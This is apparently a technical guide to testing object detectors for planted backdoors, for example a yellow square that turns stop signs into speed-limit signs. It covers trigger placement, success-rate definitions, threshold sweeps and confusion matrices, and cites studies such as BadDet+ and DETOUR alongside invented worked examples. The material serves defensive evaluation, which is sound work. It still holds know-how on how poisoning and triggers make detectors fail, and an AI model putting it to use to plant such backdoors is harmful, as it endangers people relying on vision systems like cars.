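### Choosing which objects get the trigger

If a photograph contains twelve cars, the tester can put a trigger on all of them at once or make twelve copies with one triggered car each. *BadDet+* uses separate copies, which is the better choice for the main test. If all twelve cars have triggers, the tester cannot tell whether a car vanished because of its own trigger or a neighbour's. Separate copies avoid this problem, and the eleven cars without triggers in each copy show whether the effect is local or global. This method requires 25 versions of the photograph (one plain, twelve with a control patch and twelve with a trigger) instead of three.

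Putting the trigger on every object at once is still a useful extra test, because several people in a crowd could wear the same shirt. For a global or scene-level backdoor, one trigger per image is enough.

In crowded pictures, a patch meant for one object often falls inside the box of another, as when a patch on a cyclist also falls inside the bicycle's box. *BadDet+* put all its COCO triggers at box centres because the objects were too densely packed for random placement. A tester can also record every labelled box that the patch touches and analyse the ambiguous cases separately.

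Some objects are too small for a fair test. A patch that covers most of a distant sign would hide it from any detector. Researchers have used quite different limits:

| Source | Rule | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | The object's box must be at least five times as wide and five times as high as the trigger | The trigger covers at most 4 percent of the box |
| *BadDet+* | The trigger is a tenth of the box's shorter side, with a minimum of 4 pixels and a maximum of 24 | Objects with a shorter side under 40 pixels drop out |
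| Armory | The box must be large enough to contain the trigger | The trigger may cover nearly the whole object |

Armory's rule is too loose for testing disappearance, unless the control patch shows that the detector still finds the objects. Armory also deletes the labels for boxes that are too small, but the objects remain in the picture, so a correct detection of one counts as a false positive. It is better to keep the label, mark the object as ineligible, and ignore any detection that matches it.

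Leaving out small objects changes what the result means, so the tester should report how many were excluded. A success rate for large, nearby signs may not apply to distant ones. Chan and colleagues' misclassification attack on Faster R-CNN had a success rate of 88.2 percent on VOC but only 62.8 percent on COCO. They attribute the gap to COCO's many small objects, which the detector fails to find even with the trigger. Separate results for small, medium and large objects would show the effect of size directly.

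Cheng and colleagues also restricted their disappearance test to objects that the detector found and classified correctly in the plain image. Without this restriction, a sign that the detector always misses would count as a success for the attack. But the suspect detector and the reference model will not find exactly the same objects in the plain images, so the restriction would give them different test sets. The tester can avoid this by keeping all eligible objects and recording which ones each model finds in the plain image.

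### Testing several sizes

A sticker on a stop sign covers the same share of the sign at any distance, so its size in pixels grows as the car approaches. But some attack papers test only one size in pixels. Cheng and colleagues scattered triggers of a fixed size over the backgrounds of training images to teach the detector to treat the trigger as background and ignore any object that carried it. They tested the attack with triggers of the same size.

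*BadDet+*, which calls this attack Align, repeated it on three detectors. It tested each one with triggers of the original size and with triggers scaled to the object:

| Detector | Objects that disappeared, fixed-size trigger | Objects that disappeared, scaled trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 61.81% | 38.23% |
| FCOS | 55.98% | 33.35% |
| DINO | 50.66% | 32.15% |

Each row describes a single trained model, so the difference comes from the test. *BadDet+* also trained a Faster R-CNN with triggers of random sizes, and that model's success rate was 61.63 percent with fixed-size triggers and 61.93 percent with scaled ones. This suggests that the original detector had mostly learned to respond to one size, not that scaled triggers are weaker in general.

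For the original Faster R-CNN, the 61.81 percent figure is closer to what an attacker could achieve by controlling the trigger's size in the image, while the 38.23 percent figure is a better guide to what to expect from a sticker that cameras photograph from many distances.

A larger change in size can hide a backdoor almost completely. *DETOUR* trained a DETR detector with a 50-pixel trigger in the top-left corner of the image and then resized the trigger at test time. The attack succeeded 87 percent of the time at 50 pixels, about 70 percent at 100 pixels, and less than 10 percent at 10 pixels. The tester should therefore try several sizes. Each size needs its own control patch, because larger patches also cover more of the object.

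### Testing several positions

Position can matter even more than size. In another experiment, *DETOUR* planted simple patch backdoors in DETR and measured each model's success rate twice, once with the trigger in the position used for the attack and once averaged over positions across the image:

| Attack | Trigger in its usual position | Average over many positions |
|---|---|---|
| Misclassification of all objects | 85.23% | 4.45% |
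| Disappearance | 96.66% | 16.15% |
| Generation | 100.00% | 27.40% |

A tester who put the trigger in the middle of the image would probably have missed the misclassification backdoor, while one who used only the original position would have found it but greatly overestimated the danger from a trigger that could appear anywhere. Testers should therefore report the success rate at the worst position as well as the average across positions.

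*DETOUR* also found that these backdoors often work when the trigger is close to its original position. When it moved a 50-pixel trigger a few pixels at a time near the corner used in training, the success rate averaged about 83 percent, so the tester doesn't need to try every pixel. For its wider search, *DETOUR* moved the trigger in steps of 50 pixels, which gives 144 positions in an image of 640 by 640 pixels. Trying all of them would be excessive for every test image but is feasible for a few dozen images.

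Chan and colleagues report that random trigger positions gave about the same results as fixed ones, with 67.8 percent of people disappearing from the detector's output compared with 67.3 percent. But they also used random positions in training. An attacker can therefore teach a detector to respond to a trigger in many places, but the experiment did not test whether a detector trained with one position will respond to others.

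*BadDet+* compared fixed and random positions on the Mapillary Traffic Sign Dataset (MTSD), a collection of labelled street photographs. The fixed results are averages for triggers high on the sign, low on the sign, and in both places. The random triggers could be anywhere in the sign's box. These are the shares of signs that disappeared:

| Attack | Detector | Fixed positions | Random positions |
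|---|---|---|---|
| UBA | YOLOv5 | 65.32% | 22.63% |
| UBA | FCOS | 61.91% | 32.79% |
| UBA | DINO | 27.99% | 8.08% |
| BadDet+ | FCOS | 93.77% | 83.68% |
| BadDet+ | DINO | 97.75% | 92.31% |

*BadDet+* trained separate detectors for each placement and tested them with the placement they had learned. The table therefore compares attacks under different conditions and doesn't show the effect of moving the trigger after training. Even so, it shows that testing only one placement can mislead. Testing UBA, the attack of Luo and colleagues, only with fixed positions on YOLOv5 would overstate its success with random positions almost threefold. With random positions on DINO, UBA's success rate was 8.08 percent. A tester could dismiss that result because it is not far above the 6.6 percent of objects that a trigger hid from one of Cheng and colleagues' untampered detectors. Placement affected the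 BadDet+ attack much less, so a small placement effect in one attack is weak evidence of a small effect in another.

The tester also has to decide whether to define the trigger's position relative to the box or to the object. In their main experiments, Chan and colleagues put the triggers for single objects in the top-left corner of the box. On a stop sign, a patch a tenth as wide as the box would miss the sign entirely, because the sign is an octagon and leaves the corners of its square box empty. Such a test may still be informative, but it does not represent a sticker on a sign.

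### Objects that should not react and a reference model

If the hypothesis names a source class, the tester should also put the trigger on objects of other classes. Reese and colleagues call a trigger "class-conditional" if it works only on its source class. To create one, they also put the patch on objects of other classes during training and left those labels correct. A detector with this kind of backdoor would label stop signs with yellow squares as speed-limit signs, but the squares would not change how it labels lorries or warning signs. If it also labels lorries with yellow squares as speed-limit signs, the hypothesis was too narrow.

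The tester should also try the trigger on an empty road or a blank wall. A detector that reports a speed-limit sign there may have learned to recognise the yellow square itself as a speed-limit sign, which would be a generation backdoor and would have different consequences for a car. Speed-limit signs with the square are also worth including. They already belong to the target class, so they cannot show misclassification, but the detector may miss them.

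The tester runs the reference model on the same images as the suspect detector. Ideally the two have the same design, classes and input size, and similar accuracy for each class. Reese and colleagues warn that a badly trained network can look as though it has a backdoor because it constantly misclassifies some class. If the reference model is much better than the suspect detector at finding plain stop signs, the tester should compare how much the patch changes each model's error rate, not just their error rates with the patch present.

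A backdoor may survive retraining on clean data, so the reference model should come from a separate source, or from a new training run that starts with trusted weights and data, rather than from retraining the suspect detector. Gu and colleagues retrained the final layers of their backdoored US detector on clean images of Swedish signs. Its average accuracy on signs with the trigger was 61.6 percent, compared with 70.2 percent for a detector made the same way from an untampered model. Cheng and colleagues retrained a backdoored YOLOv3 on about 21,000 clean images, and the trigger still hid more than 90 percent of objects.

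### The stop-sign test set

For the invented road detector, the tester collects 300 photographs of 300 different stop signs, none of them from the training data. Each sign is at least 40 pixels wide. In the main test, the patch is a tenth as wide as the sign and sits just below the lettering. A sticky note would be about this size on a common US stop sign. The control patch is a grey square. Smaller sets of images test the other parts of the hypothesis:

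| Part of the test set (invented) | Versions | Images |
|---|---|---|
| 300 stop signs | Plain, grey square, yellow square | 900 |
| 50 of these signs, with three patch sizes and four positions | Grey square, yellow square | 1,200 |
| The same 50 signs, with the main size and position | Blue square | 50 |
| 50 objects from each of the other nine classes | Plain, grey square, yellow square | 1,350 |
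| 100 scenes with an empty patch of road or wall | Plain, grey square, yellow square | 300 |

This comes to 3,800 images, or 7,600 runs, since each image goes through both the suspect detector and the reference model. At ten images per second, the runs take less than 13 minutes. Choosing the photographs and checking the labels will take far longer.

For each patched image, the tester records the original photograph, the object that carries the patch, and the patch's colour, position and size after resizing. Saving the low-confidence boxes as well lets the tester apply a different threshold later without rerunning the detectors.

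If the yellow square works much better at the top of the sign than below the lettering in the size and position tests, the tester should repeat the test at the top on the signs that were not among the 50, with a grey square for comparison. With twelve combinations of size and position and only 50 signs, the best result may be partly due to luck.

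## Counting attack successes object by object

Running the detectors on the stop-sign test set produces thousands of boxes. To turn them into a success rate, the tester has to decide which boxes to count, what qualifies as a success and what to divide by. Researchers have made these choices differently, so the same boxes can give a high or low success rate.

### Defining success for each effect

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered objects, or of triggers, for which the attack has its intended effect. In the definitions below, a predicted box covers an object if its IoU with the object's labelled box is at least 0.5 and its confidence is at least the product's threshold.

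| Effect | Success | Divide by |
|---|---|---|
| Misclassification | At least one box of the target class covers the triggered object | All triggered objects of the source class |
| Disappearance | No box of any class covers the triggered object | All triggered objects of the source class |
| Generation | A box of the target class appears at the trigger and is absent without it | All triggers placed away from real objects |

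Each object or trigger counts once, however many boxes the detector puts on it. Chan and colleagues instead define generation ASR as the number of target-class boxes on the triggers divided by the number of triggers. Taken literally, this definition would count a trigger with two such boxes twice.

If one trigger affects the whole image, the tester divides the number of successes by the number of objects the trigger could change. For their global attack, Chan and colleagues divide by the number of objects that are not already people.

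### The same boxes, four success rates

Definitions of disappearance differ a lot. In *Mask-Based Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection*, Shin (2024) used almost invisible changes to an object's pixels as triggers and compared the detector's output with and without them. The attack succeeds if the detector finds an object in the plain image but, when the trigger is present, has no box there with IoU and confidence above 0.5.

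In an invented test, a tester puts a trigger on 100 pedestrians, of whom the detector found 90 in the plain images. With the trigger, the results are:

| Detector output with the trigger (invented) | Pedestrians |
|---|---|
| A person box with a confidence above 0.5 | 18 |
| Only a person box with a confidence between 0.05 and 0.5 | 20 |
| Only a bicycle box with a confidence above 0.5 | 12 |
| No box, but a person box in the plain image | 40 |
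| No box in either image | 10 |

Four published definitions give four different success rates for this output:

| Definition | What counts as a disappearance | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Armory | No box of any class, counting boxes with a confidence of 0.05 or more | 50 / 100 = 50% |
| Shin | No box of any class above 0.5, among pedestrians found in the plain image | 60 / 90 = 67% |
| Chan and colleagues | The person box from the plain image is gone or has fallen below 0.5 | 72 / 100 = 72% |
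| *BadDet+*, with a confidence threshold of 0.5 | No person box | 82 / 100 = 82% |

Much of the spread comes from the 20 faint person boxes, which count as detections only under Armory's definition. Armory's low default threshold suits a detector that is not very confident after a short training run. *BadDet+* specifies an IoU threshold of 0.5 but no confidence threshold. If boxes with a confidence of 0.05 also counted there, the rate under its definition would fall from 82 to 62 percent.

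The definitions also treat the ten pedestrians missing from both outputs differently. Shin's results suggest that it leaves such objects out of the denominator, although its description of the ASR as a share of all triggers inserted could mean that they stay in. The reported disappearance rate on the detector YOLOv5 is 99.87 percent. If the missed objects stayed in, the detector would have had to find at least 99.87 percent of the objects in the plain images, which is unlikely with a clean mAP of 90.66.

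Whether the 12 pedestrians reported as bicycles count as attack successes depends on what the product does. A car would probably brake for a bicycle too, but a system that counts people would miss them. It therefore makes sense to report both the share of objects with no box at all and the share without a box of the correct class. Here, at a threshold of 0.5, those shares are 70 and 82 percent.

For misclassification, Chan and colleagues, Armory and *BadDet+* all check whether the detector reports the target class. Shin requires only that the object be misclassified, so a stop sign reported as a warning sign could count as a success even if the attacker wanted a speed-limit sign.

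Papers on generation attacks differ mainly in whether they count triggers or images. Chan and colleagues counted phantoms on the triggers and found success rates of 95.4 to 98.3 percent. *DETOUR* counts an image as a success if it contains any target-class box whose IoU with every real object is below the threshold. If an image has four triggers, each with an independent 50 percent chance of producing a phantom, the success rate is 50 percent per trigger but 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94 percent, per image. The phantom also doesn't have to be near a trigger, so an ordinary target-class false alarm elsewhere in the image counts as a success. *CIS-BA* (2025) counts video frames instead, and adds a false trigger rate for frames in which the attack should not work.

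The problem also affects attacks that alter images to fool ordinary detectors, which Winter, Martini and colleagues (2026) reviewed in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection*. One study they reviewed accepted boxes with an IoU above 0.3, while another required 0.5 and used a different confidence threshold for each detector. Winter and colleagues concluded that such success rates cannot be compared directly across papers.

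### When a detector reports both classes

A high misclassification ASR means the wrong label appears often, but the correct label may still be there. For example, a detector can put two overlapping boxes on a car, one labelled "car" and the other "person". Many detectors remove duplicates separately for each class, so both boxes remain and the attack counts as a complete success in the ASR.

*BadDet+* therefore adds the true detection rate (TDR), the share of triggered objects that the detector still covers with at least one box of the correct class. ASR and TDR should use the same thresholds.

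In a test on COCO with the detector FCOS, *BadDet+* compared its own misclassification attack with that of Chan and colleagues:

| Attack on FCOS | ASR | TDR |
|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | 99.45% | 75.94% |
| BadDet+ | 99.28% | 2.78% |

The ASRs are almost equal, but with the older attack 75.94 percent of objects kept their correct label. Only 0.55 percent lacked the target label, so at least 75.94 − 0.55 = 75.39 percent had both labels. The older attack therefore replaced the correct label on only about 24 percent of objects, compared with about 97 percent for BadDet+.

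More generally, the share of objects with both labels is at least ASR + TDR − 100 percent. A reader can use this to check for duplicate labels even if a paper reports only the two rates.

The gap between the two attacks depends on the detector. *BadDet+* also repeated Chan and colleagues' attack on the street signs in MTSD, with the trigger at random positions on the sign:

| Detector | ASR | TDR |
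|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 84.90% | 66.96% |
| Faster R-CNN | 93.96% | 97.87% |
| DINO | 83.39% | 14.35% |
| YOLOv5 | 93.25% | 7.64% |

The ASRs of Faster R-CNN and YOLOv5 are less than one point apart. But YOLOv5 lost the correct label on more than 90% of signs, while Faster R-CNN lost it on only about 2%, and those losses could easily be ordinary misses. A car that looks for any stop-sign box would be in much more danger with YOLOv5.

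The way a detector scores classes may explain some duplicates. FCOS, DINO and YOLO score each class independently, so a high score for one class does not lower the score for another. In Faster R-CNN, raising one class's score for a candidate box lowers the others, yet it had the most duplicates in this test. The two labels on an object probably come from separate candidate boxes, or one of them has a low score. Because *BadDet+* gives no confidence threshold for TDR either, some surviving labels could score too low for a product to act on.

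Poisoning more of the training data removed the duplicates in DINO and YOLO, but FCOS and Faster R-CNN still produced some even at the maximum poisoning rate. BadDet+ removes most of them by changing the training process to penalise the model whenever it confidently gives a triggered object its correct class.

### Counting the stop signs

For the invented road detector, the tester sorts each of the 300 signs into one of four outcomes. These are the results for the suspect detector at the product's confidence threshold of 0.5:

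| Outcome (invented) | Yellow square (trigger) | Grey square (control) |
|---|---|---|
| Only a speed-limit sign | 150 | 3 |
| Both a speed-limit sign and a stop sign | 90 | 0 |
| Only a stop sign | 45 | 279 |
| No box | 15 | 18 |

With the yellow square, the ASR is (150 + 90) / 300 = 80 percent and the TDR is (90 + 45) / 300 = 45 percent. The detector fully replaces the correct label on 150 signs, or 50 percent. With the grey square, the ASR is 1 percent and the TDR is 93 percent, so covering part of the sign alone does not explain the loss of correct labels.

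The trigger does not make signs disappear, since the share with no box is 5 percent with the yellow square and 6 percent with the grey one. *BadDet+* defines disappearance more loosely, requiring only that the correct class be missing. Under that definition, the disappearance rate would be 165 / 300 = 55 percent, and a reader could mistake a misclassification backdoor for a disappearance backdoor.

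The danger from the 90 signs with two labels depends on how the car uses the boxes. If it stops whenever there is a stop-sign box, it fails at the 150 signs with only the wrong label and the 15 with no box, or 55 percent of the total. If it uses only the most confident box on each sign, it also fails at any of the 90 signs where the speed-limit box is the more confident one. If that is true of 60 of them, the car fails at 150 + 60 + 15 = 225 signs, or 75 percent.

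Winter and colleagues propose a measure that fits the second kind of car. Their Classification Success Ratio (CSR) checks whether the most confident box covering each object has the correct class. Here it would be (45 + 30) / 300 = 25 percent, well below the TDR of 45 percent. They also report APloc, the average precision after merging all classes into one. It mainly measures whether the detector still finds objects. In their tests, an attack designed to mislabel objects lowered the CSR of YOLOv3 by 51.0 percent but its APloc by only 19.5 percent. APloc is harder to interpret when objects have two labels, because the second box on a sign becomes a false positive once the classes are merged.

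The tester can also get the ASR and TDR from ordinary scoring software by using both sets of labels, as Armory's *Measurement Overview* describes. The share of triggered signs that the software counts as correctly detected is the TDR when it uses the correct labels and the ASR when it uses the attacker's labels.

### Error rates and their clean baselines

A tester who does not know the intended effect needs counts that cover several kinds of error. Armory's *metrics package* calculates four, with default IoU and confidence thresholds of 0.5:

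- The true-positive rate is the share of labelled objects covered by a box with the correct class.
- The misclassification rate is the share covered by a box with the wrong class.
- The disappearance rate is 100 percent minus the other two rates.
- Hallucinations per image are boxes that do not overlap any labelled object enough to reach the IoU threshold.

The subtraction works only if each object has a single outcome. In the stop-sign example, 45 percent of the triggered signs have a correct box and 80 percent have a wrong one, so subtracting both from 100 would give a disappearance rate of −25 percent. If the correct label takes priority on signs with both, the rates become 45 percent correct, 50 percent wrong and 5 percent disappeared. If the wrong label takes priority, they become 15, 80 and 5 percent. Before using a tool that calculates these rates, the tester should run it on a made-up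 image in which one object has both a correct and a wrong box.

The rates also include every labelled object in the image. Suppose a photograph shows twelve cars and the detector misses only the one with the trigger. The disappearance rate is then 1/12, or about 8 percent, although the attack succeeded completely. To measure the ASR, the tester has to count only the triggered car.

Averaging miss rates across images can also distort the result. If the detector misses the only sign in one image and finds all nine in another, the average miss rate is 50 percent, even though the detector missed only one sign in ten. Dividing the total number of missed objects by the total number of objects across all images is safer.

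Armory's *CARLA Object Detection Baseline Evaluations* gives these counts for images from CARLA, a driving simulator. The attacks are adversarial patches, patterns optimised to fool a detector that has no backdoor, but they cause the same kinds of error. These are the rounded results for camera images on the two test sets, without any defence:

| Images and attack | mAP | True positives | Misclassified | Disappeared | False boxes per image |
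|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street, none | 0.79 | 82% | 3% | 16% | 4.10 |
| Street, Robust DPatch | 0.72 | 65% | 3% | 32% | 4.80 |
| Street, Adversarial Patch | 0.38 | 57% | 3% | 40% | 42.55 |
| Overhead, none | 0.60 | 55% | 3% | 42% | 3.60 |
| Overhead, Adversarial Patch | 0.04 | 19% | 0% | 81% | 54.10 |

The detector missed 42 percent of the objects in the overhead images before any attack, so a disappearance rate of 81 percent means the patch added only 39 points. The detector also normally draws four false boxes per street image. *DETOUR*'s untargeted generation rule accepts a phantom of any class, so many of these images might count as successes without a trigger.

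As with UBA, false boxes probably account for much of the drop in mAP. The detector correctly detected similar shares of street objects with either patch, but the second patch produced about nine times as many false boxes and a much lower mAP. The test sets had only 20 street items and 15 overhead items, so small differences between rows mean little.

Backdoor tests need similar baselines. In *FBAO*, Wang, Shen and colleagues planted a misclassification backdoor triggered by faint noise. Untampered detectors had attack success rates of 3.13 to 5.87 percent on the triggered images at an IoU threshold of 0.3. The backdoored detectors had rates of 0.54 to 1.68 percent on plain images. With the trigger, their rates rose to 61.36 to 75.72 percent, far above both baselines.

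### Changing the thresholds

Wang and colleagues split the target-class detections of triggered objects into two rates. The object-based attack success rate (OASR) covers detections whose box has an IoU with the object at or above a threshold. The object-based miss-triggering rate (OMR) covers those below the threshold. Both rates use the number of triggered objects as the denominator.

They calculated both rates at IoU thresholds of 0, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8. These are the OASRs for four attacks on Faster R-CNN with VOC images. The second and third rows show Chan and colleagues' attacks on single objects and whole images. FIBA was originally designed for image classifiers.

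| Attack | IoU 0 | IoU 0.3 | IoU 0.5 | IoU 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FBAO | 63.56% | 61.36% | 58.57% | 36.24% |
| Single-object misclassification | 49.53% | 39.76% | 32.76% | 20.98% |
| Global misclassification | 29.13% | 20.46% | 15.23% | 3.46% |
| FIBA | 55.52% | 15.47% | 4.35% | 0% |

FIBA ranks second at the loosest threshold but is already last at 0.3. Its OMR rises from 23.87 to 79.38 percent across the table, while the sum of its two rates stays at about 79 percent. FIBA still makes the detector output the target class, but most of the boxes are poorly placed. Wang and colleagues suggest that FIBA's trigger, which covers the whole image, makes objects harder for the detector to locate.

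The FIBA paper treats a high OMR as a weakness of the attack. But a misplaced box may still be dangerous, because a car can act on a false speed limit even if the box is not exactly on the sign. A test based only on an IoU threshold of 0.5 could therefore miss most of FIBA's effect.

The choice of threshold also affects reported success rates. Wang and colleagues' main result, an OASR of over 63.04 percent, is the lowest figure from their repeated runs at a threshold of 0. The lowest figure drops to 58.15 percent at 0.5 and 35.71 percent at 0.8. They attribute the fall mainly to small objects, for which a slight shift in the box matters more. A box shifted 4 pixels sideways has an IoU of 0.92 for an object 100 pixels wide but only 0.67 for one 20 pixels wide.

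Other results barely depend on the IoU threshold. When *BadDet+* varied it from 0.5 to 0.95 for its own misclassification attack, ASR and TDR stayed stable up to 0.8 and began to fall above that.

The same applies to the confidence threshold. In the disappearance attack of Chan and colleagues, more than 80 percent of the vanished boxes had a confidence below 0.15, so lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.15 would not bring most of them back. In their single-object misclassification attack, more than 80 percent of the wrong labels had a confidence above 0.93, so a product with a threshold as high as 0.93 would still report most of them.

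For the stop signs, the sweep gives a less comfortable result:

| Confidence threshold (invented) | ASR, yellow square | TDR, yellow square | TDR, grey square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 84% | 70% | 96% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 45% | 93% |
| 0.7 | 74% | 12% | 88% |

The ASR changes little, but the TDR falls from 70 to 12 percent. Most of the remaining stop-sign boxes have a confidence between 0.3 and 0.7, so 45 percent of signs keep their correct label only near the current threshold. If an engineer raised the threshold to 0.7 to reduce false alarms, the car would miss 88 percent of the stop signs with a yellow square, compared with 12 percent of those with a grey one.

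Raising either threshold leaves fewer boxes to count, so misclassification ASR and TDR can only fall, while the disappearance rate can only rise. A strict enough threshold makes objects seem to disappear from any detector, so the sweep has to include the control patch and the reference model.

### The minimum to report

mAP is a poor measure of disappearance, as the comparison of UBA on three detectors showed, and no single success rate replaces it. For each rate, the tester should give the raw counts, both thresholds and the number of objects excluded, with the same figures for the control patch and the reference model. The results should also include at least one confidence threshold below the product's and one above it.

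| Attack effect | Minimum set of numbers |
|---|---|
| Misclassification of one object | ASR, TDR, share fully replaced by the target class, share with no box |
| Misclassification of all objects | The same four numbers, over all objects in the image that are not already in the target class |
| Disappearance | Share with no box of any class, TDR, share found in the plain images |
| Generation | Share of triggers with a new target-class box, false boxes per image with and without the trigger |
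| Box displacement | TDR at IoU thresholds of 0.5 and 0.75, average change in box height |
| Scene-level flood or blindness | TDR over all objects in the image, false boxes per image, processing time per frame |

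## Comparing confusion between each pair of classes

Testers can calculate the success rates above only if they know which class the attacker wants the detector to report. Investigators who find only an odd sticker don't know this, so they have to count every combination of true class and reported class. A confusion matrix is a table of these counts, with a row for each true class and a column for each class the detector can report. If a backdoor makes the detector report stop signs as speed-limit signs, the count for that pair of classes becomes very large, even if nobody suspected that pair.

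### Building the matrix

AP scoring treats each class separately, so if a detector reports 220 stop signs as speed-limit signs, they count as 220 missed stop signs and 220 false speed-limit signs. The counts would be the same if the detector had missed 220 stop signs entirely and reported 220 speed-limit signs on empty road.

To keep the two halves of each error together, the tester matches boxes to objects by overlap and only then compares their classes. *Seeing without Looking* (2019), which studies how to adjust detectors' confidence scores, matched boxes this way to find out what kinds of mistakes detectors make. For a confusion matrix, the steps are:

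1. Discard all boxes below the product's confidence threshold.
2. Calculate the IoU of every remaining box with every labelled object, whatever their classes.
3. Starting with the most confident box, match each box to the free object it overlaps most, provided the IoU is above 0.5.
4. For each match, add one to the cell for the object's true class and the box's class.
5. Count each unmatched object in an extra "missed" column, and each unmatched box in an extra "background" row.

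A detector with ten classes therefore has an 11-by-11 matrix. The corner cell stays empty because object detection has no true negatives, as *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (2023) notes. Nobody can count all the places where a detector correctly reported nothing.

The current code from Ultralytics, which publishes widely used YOLO detectors, follows these steps. Its default confidence threshold is 0.25, so a tester may need to change it to match the product's. Ultralytics puts the true classes in the columns, while MathWorks and this section put them in the rows.

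Dividing each row by its number of objects gives shares of each true class. An older function from the software company Roboflow puts true classes in the rows, but its plot instead divides each column by its total. The stop-sign cell then gives the share of reported speed-limit signs that are really stop signs, which depends on the mix of objects in the test set. If the test set also has 50 real speed-limit signs and the detector finds them all, the 220 stop signs reported as speed-limit signs make up 81 percent of the column. With 2,000 real speed-limit signs, they make up only 10 percent, although the backdoor is equally strong. The background row has no true number of objects, so the tester should divide it by the number of images or triggers.

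Reading the numbers is safer than reading the plot, because Ultralytics leaves cells below 0.5 percent blank in its normalised plot and draws only some of the classes for detectors with 100 or more. With exactly 100 classes, it draws every second one, so only about a quarter of the class pairs appear.

Like the ASR, the main matrix should count only the object that carries the trigger. The tester still has to match all the boxes in the photograph first, or correct boxes on other objects would look like false detections. The other objects can go into a second matrix.

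### Signs with two labels

With the yellow square, the invented road detector gave 90 of the 300 stop signs both a stop-sign box and a speed-limit box. A confusion matrix counts each sign once, so the tester needs a rule for choosing between the boxes. The earlier estimate for a car that uses only the most confident box was based on the speed-limit box scoring higher on 60 of these signs. If the speed-limit box has the higher saved score on 70 instead, the matrix counts those 70 as speed-limit signs and the other 20 as stop signs.

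Roboflow's function instead gives priority to boxes of the correct class, so it counts all 90 as stop signs:

| Matching rule (invented counts) | Speed-limit sign | Stop sign | Missed | Spare boxes in the background row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most confident box first | 150 + 70 = 220 | 45 + 20 = 65 | 15 | 70 stop signs, 20 speed-limit signs |
| Correct class first | 150 | 45 + 90 = 135 | 15 | 90 speed-limit signs |

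Both rules are defensible. Putting the correct class first suits a car that stops for any stop-sign box, while putting confidence first suits one that uses only the box with the highest confidence. The first rule's count of 135 correct signs matches the TDR of 45 percent. *Fine-tuned Pre-trained Mask R-CNN Models for Surface Object Detection* (2020) changed its counting procedure because prioritizing IoU seemed to reject some correct detections. The tester should name the rule in the report and use the same one for every matrix.

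The spare boxes need care under either rule, because both programs put them in the background row even though they are on real signs. A tester could easily mistake ninety false speed-limit signs in that row for a generation attack, but can avoid this by separately listing the spare boxes that overlap a matched object.

### Subtracting the control patch and the reference model

A single matrix mixes the backdoor with the detector's ordinary mistakes. To separate them, the tester subtracts the control-patch matrix from the triggered matrix, does the same for the reference model, and then subtracts the reference model's result from the suspect detector's. This is the stop-sign row, using the most confident label for each sign:

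| Stop signs (invented) | Speed-limit sign | Warning sign | Stop sign | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspect detector, yellow square | 220 | 0 | 65 | 15 |
| Suspect detector, grey square | 3 | 0 | 279 | 18 |
| Change in suspect detector | +217 | 0 | −214 | −3 |
| Reference model, yellow square | 5 | 10 | 268 | 17 |
| Reference model, grey square | 2 | 1 | 280 | 17 |
| Change in reference model | +3 | +9 | −12 | 0 |
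| Difference between the changes | +214 | −9 | −202 | −3 |

The changes in each row add up to zero because the number of signs is fixed. The yellow square moved 217 more signs into the speed-limit column than the grey one did, and only three of those can be attributed to how the untampered reference model reacts to yellow. That leaves 214 signs, or 71 percent. The reference model also mistook ten signs with yellow squares for warning signs, an ordinary confusion between yellow objects. The suspect detector did not make this mistake.

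The tester repeats the subtraction for every class and ranks the cells by their change as a percentage of the row. Ten classes have 90 pairs of true and wrong class, ten "missed" cells and ten background cells. With 110 cells, some changes will look large by chance, so the tester has to correct for the number of comparisons. These are the largest increases in the example, for 300 stop signs and 50 objects of each other class:

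| True class and outcome (invented) | Change in suspect detector | Change in reference model | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign, reported as speed-limit sign | +72.3 | +1.0 | +71.3 |
| Warning sign, reported as speed-limit sign | +6.0 | 0.0 | +6.0 |
| Person, reported as bicycle | +4.0 | 0.0 | +4.0 |
| Lorry, missed | +6.0 | +4.0 | +2.0 |

The last step is to look at the photographs behind the largest cells. In the example, only the stop signs show a consistent failure. The six points for warning signs come from three signs on which the two classes had almost equal scores even with the grey square, so a tiny change in the image was enough to swap them. The four points for people come from two cyclists. The detector missed the riders but drew two boxes on each bicycle, and the matching rule assigned the spare box to the rider.

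### What each attack does to the matrix

After the subtraction, different attacks leave different patterns:

| Attack | Pattern in the difference matrix |
|---|---|
| One class to one other class | In one row, the correct cell falls and one wrong cell rises |
| Many classes to one class | One column rises in many rows |
| Every class to a different class | One wrong cell rises in every row |
| Any class to a random wrong class | The correct cells fall, and small increases spread along each row |
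| Disappearance | The "missed" column rises for the source class |
| Generation | The background row rises for the target class |
| Scene-level flood | The background row rises, often for several classes |
| Scene-level blindness | The "missed" column rises in every row |

The stop-sign backdoor that Gu and colleagues planted in Faster R-CNN in 2017 is an early example of the first pattern. The backdoor worked on 90.3 percent of stop signs with the yellow square, 94.2 percent with a picture of a bomb, and 93.7 percent with a picture of a flower. The paper does not report how often an untampered detector mistook these stop signs for speed-limit signs. But its untampered detector classified 81.3 percent of stop signs with the yellow square correctly, so it can have mistaken at most 18.7 percent for speed-limit signs. The backdoor therefore accounts for at least 71.6 of the 90.3 percentage points.

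Gu and colleagues also trained a detector to give signs with the yellow square a random wrong class. Its accuracy on these signs was 1.3 percent, compared with 82.0 percent for the untampered detector. With only three classes of sign, the errors in each row fell into just two cells. With 80 classes, an even spread would put only about 1.3 percent of a row's objects in each wrong cell, so no single cell would stand out. The tester should therefore rank the falls in the correct cells as well as the rises in the wrong ones.

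Checking only the pairs that seem useful to an attacker would be risky. In a simpler experiment on handwritten digits, Gu and colleagues tried a backdoor attack on all 90 pairs of source and target digit, and each attack worked on at least 99.9 percent of triggered images.

#### One target class, with uneven success

The misclassification attacks of Chan and colleagues aim to make a detector label every object as a person, so the person column should rise in every row except the one for person. The rise can be very uneven. After they fine-tuned detectors with a backdoor learned from COCO on clean VOC images, the overall success rates were between 13.9 and 18.1 percent, but the detectors still labelled 38 percent of cars as people, compared with 5 percent of televisions.

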